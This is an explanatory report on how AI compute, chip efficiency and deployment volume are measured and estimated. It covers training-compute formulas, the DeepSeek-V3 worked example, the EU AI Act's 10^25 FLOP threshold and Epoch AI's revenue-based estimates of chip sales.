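# Measuring and forecasting AI compute, efficiency and deployment volume

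## What the indicators measure and how they fit together

AI compute indicators measure the computation that goes into an AI model, the number and speed of the chips that do it, the electricity those chips draw, and the volume of text and other output that people get from AI. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, which compiles it from company accounts, satellite images, building permits and press reports.

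Forecasters want to know how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing and what might stop it. Epoch AI argues that the construction of large data centres gives an early, concrete signal of both. Regulators usually want to know whether something exceeds a threshold. Under the EU AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, fifty times the threshold. US export controls set similar thresholds for individual chips, based on what IFP, a Washington think tank, calls total processing performance.

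Investors ask whether AI revenue will ever cover its costs, while grid planners ask how much power AI will need and where. The Stanford AI Index 2026, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, put AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts worldwide in late 2025. Chips accounted for 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment accounted for the rest. Counting only the chips would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of 2.5.

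### The basic units

Training produces a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well on examples. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, then runs it for as long as anyone wants to use it.

Training and running AI models both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a fleet of chips. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, and it is easy to misread a headline by confusing them.

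The speed on a chip's data sheet is its peak speed. Real workloads run slower because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s that averages 400 trillion has a utilisation of 40%, and it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day instead of 8.6 × 10^19. Calculations that allow for the waiting can still be too high. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI checked its model of inference speed by running Kimi K3, a large language model, on Nvidia's GB300 chip, and got about half the output it had calculated.

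Peak speed also depends on number precision, which is how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses to store each number. Numbers stored in 8 or 4 bits are less exact than those stored in 16, but the chip processes them faster. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A peak speed quoted without its number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or four. Over the past decade, developers gained considerable speed by moving from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but they have little or no room left to go lower.

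Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Tokens are the natural measure of how much a model produces, but a poor measure of the output's value, because a million tokens may contain a working program or only failed attempts at one.

Chip counts are not very informative because chips differ so much in speed. In the first quarter of 2024, on Epoch AI's estimates, Google took delivery of about 416,000 of its TPU v5e chips while Nvidia sold about 551,000 of its H100 and H200 chips. Google's total was three quarters of Nvidia's by units but 15% by computing power, since a v5e has about a fifth of the speed of an H100. Analysts therefore convert each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses the highest speed each chip reaches with numbers of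 8 bits or more, and its conversions imply about 2,000 trillion operations per second for one H100. H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so two chips with the same rating can differ widely in how many tokens they produce.

The rest of this report also distinguishes between stocks and flows. A stock is the amount that exists on a given date, such as all the chips in the world's data centres. A flow is the amount added or used over a period, such as chips sold in a quarter, FLOP performed in a day or tokens generated in a month.

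### Growth factors and doubling times

Analysts quote growth either as a yearly factor g (2.5x means that the quantity ends the year at two and a half times its starting level) or as a doubling time T in months. If growth is steady, the quantity multiplies by g^(T/12) over T months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

$$T = \frac{12 \times \ln 2}{\ln g}$$

For g = 2.5, ln g is 0.916 and T is 8.32 / 0.916, or about 9 months. For g = 3.3, ln g is 1.194 and T is about 7 months. The annual growth factor for a doubling time of T months is g = 2^(12/T).

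The formula is useful for checking published figures. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives the gain in energy efficiency as roughly 40% a year and, in the same sentence, as a doubling every 2.7 years. These figures disagree, because efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in about 2.1 years, while a doubling every 2.7 years is growth of 29% a year. The overview also says that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. That works out at 32% a year, so the slower figure is probably more accurate.

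The two growth factors in the worked examples both come from Epoch AI but measure different things. The older figure, 3.3x a year since 2022, is growth in the stock, the world's total AI computing capacity. The more recent headline figure from October 2026, 2.5x a year since 2024, is growth in the flow, the capacity that chip designers sell each quarter. That flow grew roughly 6x in 2023 before it slowed.

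When growth in a flow slows, the stock keeps growing faster than the flow for some time. Suppose yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units (invented figures), so that they grow 6x in the first year and 2.5x a year after that. The accumulated stock is then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units, and its growth falls from 7x to 3.1x to 2.7x, gradually approaching 2.5x. The actual stock seems to have followed a similar pattern, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth of 2.6x for the latest year.

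Even careful newspapers confuse the number of AI chips with their total computing power. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the world had about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million is a count of chips shipped by late 2025, but its nine months is the doubling time of the computing power sold per quarter. That computing power rises partly because newer chips are faster, so the number of chips must grow more slowly. If the trend held, the total by the end of 2028 would be roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, but the number of chips would be lower.

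### From spending to useful work

The indicators form a chain. Spending buys chips. Chips running for a time give compute. Compute and software efficiency give tokens, and tokens and model quality give useful work. In symbols, the middle of the chain is

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{FLOP spent on inference}}{\text{FLOP per token}}$$

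A hypothetical company shows how the indicators fit together. It spends $1 billion on 25,000 chips, at $40,000 each including installation. Each chip has a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and utilisation is 10%, so the fleet performs 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the company's model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the fleet can process about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. If customers use a million tokens for each attempt at a programming task, and half of the attempts succeed, the fleet completes about 1.1 million tasks a day. If utilisation were 20%, the daily totals for FLOP, tokens and tasks would all double, and an outsider would have trouble telling which utilisation figure was right.

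What an outsider can know gets worse along the chain:

| Link | Disclosed | Estimated | Unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending buys chips | Capital spending of listed companies; chip designers' revenue | Prices; units sold of each chip | Most private contracts |
| Chips running for a time give compute | Peak speeds | Installed capacity; who uses it | Utilisation inside private fleets |
| Compute and software efficiency give tokens | Occasional company figures; public speed tests | What the world's chips could produce | Most of what they do produce |
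| Tokens and model quality give useful work | Revenue of some companies; benchmark scores | Total AI revenue | The work itself and its value |

The first link relies on audited accounts. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had a combined $230 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), although that sum also covers buildings and non-AI equipment. On the seller's side, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from data-centre computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. But Nvidia does not consistently break its sales down by chip, and other designers disclose less, so converting dollars to chips already requires estimating prices and the product mix.

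At the second link, an analyst has to find out who uses the chips and how heavily. Many AI developers rent their computers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns. Its estimates measure the total capacity for research, training and inference, not how much computation the chips actually perform.

Companies sometimes disclose token usage, usually as a share or milestone that suits them, but these figures can still be informative. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its coding agent, Codex, accounted for 63.3% of its enterprise users' tokens, though only 17.3% of them used it. Counting users alone would have greatly understated Codex's share of token usage.

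Nobody observes the last link directly. Revenue is the usual proxy, but it leaves out free use. According to Understanding AI, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and about 8.5% of them pay. Payment also doesn't prove that the customer got useful work in return.

The indicators grew at quite different rates over the latest year. The five companies' capital spending rose 2.2x, and the peak computing power of all AI chips rose 2.6x. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of work those chips could do for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) rose 4.6x. Annualised AI revenue rose 4.2x, to $345 billion in October 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that Understanding AI cites. The periods do not quite match, and the list mixes stocks with flows, so the ratio of one number to another does not measure a productivity gain. Still,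 an analyst relying only on the spending figures would have badly underestimated how much AI the world could run.

### Three meanings of "efficiency"

Part of the gap between those growth rates is efficiency, a word that people in the field use for at least three things.

Operations per dollar and operations per watt are properties of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 1.3x a year. The rate depends on which chips are compared. Epoch's preferred comparison, between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, shows a 17-fold gain in six years, or 1.6x a year. Performance per watt has improved at about the same rate as performance per dollar, so the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. Power demand therefore grows along with spending, even as chips become more efficient.

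Tokens per operation depends on the model, software and chip together. Counting the operations that the chips could have performed at peak speed is convenient because better utilisation then appears as a gain. Smaller models and faster memory also raise this ratio. Even for one model on one chip, it varies with how many users the operator serves at once. Serving more users gets more tokens out of the chip but makes each user wait longer, as Tom's Hardware explains in its account of the benchmark InferenceMAX. The software also changes so quickly that fixed tests go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* gives this as the reason for running the benchmark, since renamed InferenceX, as a continuing measurement.

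Capability per operation is how good a result a given amount of compute produces, and it is what most people care about. It can change quite differently from the other two. Suppose a company sells a programming service, and in the second year it installs newer chips, improves its software and switches to a model that reasons at much greater length before answering.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
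|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 2 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1.3x |
| Tokens per 10^18 operations | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2x |
| Tokens per attempt at a task | 1 million | 4 million | 4x |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 80% | 1.6x |
| Finished tasks per 10^18 operations | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8x |
| Finished tasks per dollar | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.04x |

The company could truthfully advertise 2.6 times as many tokens per dollar, but a customer who counts finished tasks would see an improvement of 4%. Measured by finished tasks, capability per operation fell by a fifth. For a customer who cares about the hard tasks that the old model never finished at any price, the second year is far better than the first, though the ratio for those tasks has no meaningful starting value.

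Capability per operation must be measured against a specified task or a common scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Similarly, training efficiency is measured by how little compute it takes to train a model that reaches a given score. Analysts multiply physical compute by the gain in training efficiency to get what they call effective compute.

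## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much compute they used in training, but many publish enough for outsiders to estimate it. One method is to count the operations training required, and another is to count the chips and the time they ran. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the chips' utilisation.

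### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which are stored in large tables, or matrices, in each layer. To process a token, the model runs through its layers from first to last, which is called the forward pass. It multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. This multiplication and addition take 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

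In training, the computer then compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and works back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This is the backward pass, and it takes two calculations per layer. Call the layer's matrix W, the numbers coming in x, the numbers going out y, the error L, and the rate at which the error changes with y, g. The calculations for one layer are

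$$y = Wx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g$$

The equation for y is the forward pass. The one for ∂L/∂W gives the correction to the parameters, and the one for ∂L/∂x carries the error signal back to the previous layer. Each takes one multiplication and one addition for every entry of W, so training costs 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

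$$C \approx 6ND$$

A token that the model sees twice counts twice.

A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough tokens, as worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show. One unnamed model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

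Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel blocks of parameters ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Conventions for counting operations also differ. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two, to match the way chip makers quote speeds. Mixing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

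The formula also leaves out much of the computation for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text, but it stays small as long as the text is much shorter than about twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The European Commission includes a version of this condition in a footnote but mistakenly uses the number of parameters instead of the width. Any real language model would meet that version, since even for a text of a million tokens, having well over 83,000 parameters is enough.

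### Counting chips and hours

The hardware count multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak FLOP/s and utilisation. Developers often report chips and time together, as chip-hours. One of the Commission's unnamed models took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changed during training, the analyst calculates each period separately and adds the results.

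Utilisation is usually a guess. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs, so the Commission's 50% is at the top of the range. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, an early guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommended 30% for language models. The evidence for these figures is thin. When Epoch AI looked for a trend in utilisation, it had estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight rise.

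Still, the whole range from 30 to 50% is a factor of only 1.7, and a mistake about peak speed can easily cause a larger error. Peak speed depends on the number format, and the figure on a data sheet is often the speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, for example, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, with a note that both figures halve without sparsity. Large training runs do not normally use this mode, so the relevant peaks are 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

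### DeepSeek-V3 both ways

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because the company disclosed the inputs to both calculations. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

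Using all 671 billion parameters would give an estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure. It would also put the model far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the correct figure is about a third of that threshold.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), gives a figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. The formula gives 222 billion. Attention probably accounts for almost all of the difference. Using the higher figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

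For the hardware count, Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training, which leaves roughly 0.12 million for everything after the main run. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale in China, and the figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that it has the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

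Dividing the operations by what the chips could have done at peak speed in 2.67 million hours gives the utilisation:

| Peak speed | Operations possible at that speed | Utilisation from 3.3 × 10^24 | Utilisation from 3.7 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 trillion FLOP/s | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 39% |
| 8-bit, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% | 19% |
| 8-bit with sparsity, 3,958 trillion FLOP/s | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9% | 10% |

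DeepSeek's engineers measured 38.9% against the 16-bit peak, so the two methods agree very well here. (Their figure rises to 43.7% if they include the half of the attention calculation that the model has no use for. Even a measured utilisation depends on what one counts.)

Suppose DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours. Because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, an outsider might reasonably multiply the chip-hours by the 8-bit peak and a typical utilisation of 40%, and get 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the correct answer. With the 16-bit peak, the same 40% gives 3.8 × 10^24. The 40% comes from runs whose utilisation was measured against the 16-bit peak, so an analyst who uses the 8-bit peak needs to roughly halve it. The same applies to H100-equivalents, which are based on the 8-bit speed.

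### When the developer discloses nothing

Most developers of closed models publish neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so analysts have to estimate compute from the size of the cluster, the cost of training, or the model's test scores.

A cluster estimate uses the same calculation as the hardware count, but its inputs are rumours rather than data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, and about three months passed between the opening of its data centre and the end of training. If the chips ran for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, training used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But the developer may have used only half of the chips for 60 days at 30%, which gives 0.8 × 10^26, or all of them for 120 days at 50%, which gives 5.1 × 10^26. The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest, even though all three assume that the chips were using a 16-bit format.

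Cost works similarly, with one more unknown:

$$C = \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{price per chip-hour}} \times 3600 \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation}$$

If an H100-hour costs $2 to $3, $500 million buys 170 to 250 million hours. At 30 to 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is 1.8 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the training cost of xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and its compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the top of this range. The comparison works only if the cost and compute figures cover the same things. A reported "training budget" may include experiments, salaries or chips that the company will use for years, and any of these makes the compute estimate too high. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

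When other methods aren't possible, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute it knows, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. It checks the curves by leaving out some results and seeing whether the estimates hold, and it adjusts its final estimate for anything it knows about the developer's resources.

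Estimating compute from benchmark scores gives the amount that a model of ordinary efficiency would have needed. To limit the error, Epoch AI fits the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method will greatly overestimate the compute used by a model that learned from a larger one or had a lot of extra training in reasoning. Using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute would be circular, so Epoch AI labels them for exclusion from such analysis.

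Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence levels to its entries, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They correspond roughly to how much the analyst had to guess:

| What the analyst has | What is left to guess | Range of error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, or complete hardware details | Very little | 3x either way |
| Chip-hours, chip type and number format | Utilisation | 3x either way |
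| Chip-hours and chip type only | Number format, worth up to 4x, and utilisation | 10x either way |
| Second-hand reports of the cluster and the dates | Almost everything | 31x either way |
| A reported cost | Price, peak speed, utilisation, what the money covered | No standard range; several times |
| Benchmark scores | The model's efficiency | No standard range |

If an estimate could be off by 31x either way, the top of its range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI's example is the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. For estimates based on benchmark scores, a margin of error of at least a factor of ten would be sensible, because training in reasoning alone can shift the result by about that much.

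### Compute that the formulas miss

Both methods suit pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large fixed body of text. Developers now follow it with a good deal of post-training. Much of the newer post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generation takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training takes another 6. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, each training token takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per active parameter, so the usual formula applied to those tokens gives less than half of the compute. Hardware-based estimates tend to be too high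 if they use a utilisation figure from pre-training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory during generation, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

Until recently, leaving out post-training made little difference to an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so the omission lowered an estimate by only about 1%. The article also mentions an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. If post-training grew at that rate from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months. That pace could not last. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain it for one or two years at most, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10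 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). But it lasted long enough that an estimate based on pre-training alone may now be far too low.

A model's training compute might include the compute used to produce its synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a large model writes textbooks for training a small one, the small model's total might even include the compute used to train the large model. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent", raises the same question of what to count, as do failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI counts only the final training run in its comparison of GPT models, although media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

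Whether to count this earlier compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. All of it should be left out when estimating what a developer who already has the parent model and the recipe would need to repeat the final run, but most of it should be included if the aim is to estimate what a newcomer would need to build the model from nothing.

### What counts under the AI Act

A legal threshold needs one definition for everybody. For the EU AI Act's line at 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission starts from a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It then goes through particular cases:

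| Provider must count | Provider may leave out |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Training of the parent model in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Training of helper models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning |
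| | Evaluations and safety testing |
| | Failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching people something |
| | Repeating calculations in order to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100. The Commission does not explicitly say how to treat the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning, but they seem to fall under the general rule.

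Because the parent model's training compute is exempt, a student model can stay below the threshold even when it owes much of its ability to a parent far above it. For example, a developer might own a model with 200 billion active parameters that was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Generating 10 trillion tokens with this model takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer keeps the better half and uses it, with other text, to train a student with 30 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes another 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student counts as 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the threshold.

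Companies have objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, calls for an end to tracking it, on the grounds that this compute has no direct connection with the data in the final mixture. Tracking it is no doubt a nuisance when many teams generate data for many purposes, but without the requirement a developer could move a large part of its compute from training to data generation and report a lower total.

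Providers may count either operations or hardware. They must treat all operations equally whatever the number format, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The two figures for DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 and 3.7 × 10^24, are close enough to satisfy this. The margin allows for estimates made before training has finished, which are often necessary because providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold of 10^25. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the threshold, and still be within the margin. Outsiders can check much less, because even if their estimate is off by at most a factor of 3, they cannot tell whether a model reaches the threshold when the estimate lies between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25.

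The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A provider whose model is over the threshold can still argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission can change the threshold, and may have to as more efficient methods make it possible to train capable models with less compute.

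### The series so far

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. This growth rate corresponds to a doubling every 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6 months. The range reflects uncertainty about the trend among models with compute estimates, so it does not account for models without them.

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which had already been in its figures a year earlier. At 5x growth a year, the record should by then have risen from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to at least 2.5 × 10^27. A company may have completed a run that large without disclosing it, or growth may have slowed. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the data can't show which happened. The lack of a larger known run is evidence of less disclosure,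 but it isn't enough to conclude that training compute has plateaued.

The choice of models to include in the series also matters. For one study of the frontier trend, Epoch AI excluded fine-tuned versions of other models and kept only models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. This is a reasonable way to track the largest training runs, but it selects models by compute, regardless of how good they are.

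### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

For years, the distinction hardly mattered, because the best models were usually also among those trained with the most compute. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue this trend. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

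Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training had come to improve performance much more per dollar than pre-training. It roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training gives about the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

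This shows that OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Reasoning training takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and people have to prepare the tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

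All of this is inferred from spending reports, timing and the state of the market, and Epoch AI says that the exact numbers are uncertain. The weakest step is inferring less compute from a smaller model, because a developer can use a great deal of compute on a small model by training it for longer, as the Commission's example with 600 million parameters shows. The conclusion also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

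A trend based on record training runs misses cases where a leading model uses less compute than its predecessor, because a record can only rise or stay the same. At 5x a year, the largest runs would have grown about 56x in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Over the same period, according to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3x as much compute as GPT-4. Using the record trend to estimate the compute behind the best models would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of nearly 20. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did exceed 3x, but they did not clearly outperform their best rivals.

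Epoch AI expected the two series to converge again. Once post-training makes up a large share of total training compute, tripling it nearly triples the total, so it no longer offers large gains for little extra compute. For this reason, and because many more chips were on the way, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since begun to release GPT-6, but there is no public estimate of its training compute to test the prediction against.

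## Counting the AI chips that exist

Companies that design AI chips report their revenue every quarter but seldom how many chips they sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data describes how to use that revenue to estimate how many AI chips the main designers have sold since 2022, by chip model and quarter.

### From revenue to chips

The calculation is most reliable for Nvidia, the largest seller. The number of chips of model m that it sold in a quarter is

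$$N_m = \frac{R \times h \times s_m}{p_m}$$

R is Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, h is the share of it that comes from hardware, s is the chip model's share of hardware revenue, and p is the chip model's average price.

Nvidia publishes its revenue, R. Epoch AI sets h, the share of that revenue from hardware, at 95 to 99%, since the rest comes from software and cloud services. It estimates s mostly from what Nvidia tells investors about how each generation of chips is selling. Prices come from press reports and analysts, and they vary a lot. Reported prices for an H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server around the chip. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year.

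The third quarter of 2024 is a good one to try by hand because Nvidia then had only two main AI products. One was the H100 together with the H200, a version with more memory that Epoch AI counts with it. The other was the H20, a much slower chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia's computing revenue of $102.3 billion for the fiscal year works out at $25.6 billion a quarter, of which 97% is $24.8 billion. About 13% came from the H20, at a typical price of $12,200, and the rest came from the H100 and H200, at $28,200:

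$$N_{\text{H20}} = \frac{0.13 \times \$24.8\text{bn}}{\$12{,}200} \approx 264{,}000 \qquad N_{\text{H100/H200}} = \frac{0.87 \times \$24.8\text{bn}}{\$28{,}200} \approx 765{,}000$$

The published table from Epoch AI has 274,454 and 791,332, so both hand estimates are within 4%. That is partly luck, as a yearly average stands in for the quarter's actual revenue. (The table also has a cost column, which values every H100 at a flat $25,000. Anyone who uses that column to reconstruct Nvidia's revenue will get too little.)

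Epoch AI estimates the number of chips with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a range, draws a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range containing the middle 90% of results is the interval. For the H100 and H200 in this quarter, the interval is 676,000 to 930,000, so the top is 1.38 times the bottom. The price range alone would give a ratio of 1.28, so uncertainty about the price accounts for most of the width.

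In a rare direct count, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the code had been using higher prices than intended, and fixing this produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions. The Hopper figures therefore agree partly because of this adjustment, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, perhaps because the assumed prices are too high or because some Blackwell revenue was counted under Hopper.

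### From chips to H100-equivalents

To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. Its table from January 2026 has these figures for the third quarter of 2024:

| Chip | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip | Implied 8-bit peak, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 791,332 | 791,332 | 1.00 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia H20 | 274,454 | 41,050 | 0.15 | 296 |
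| Google TPU v5e | 358,295 | 71,152 | 0.20 | 393 |
| Google TPU v5p | 160,263 | 74,341 | 0.46 | 918 |
| Google TPU v6e | 40,118 | 37,219 | 0.93 | 1,836 |
| AMD, three models | 142,432 | 168,809 | 1.19 | |
| Amazon, Trainium and Inferentia | 375,000 | 132,250 | 0.35 | |
| Huawei, two models | 112,500 | 45,028 | 0.40 | |
| Total | 2,254,394 | 1,361,181 | 0.60 | |

The last column multiplies each ratio by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Epoch AI states in its documentation that it compares 8-bit speeds, without sparsity, and the ratios match outside figures. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein put the H20's total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, at 2,368. This measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits, so at 8 bits the H20 performs 2,368 / 8 = 296 trillion operations per second, the same as in the table.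 The older A100 has an 8-bit peak of 624 trillion, and 624 / 1,979 = 0.315, the ratio Epoch AI applies to it.

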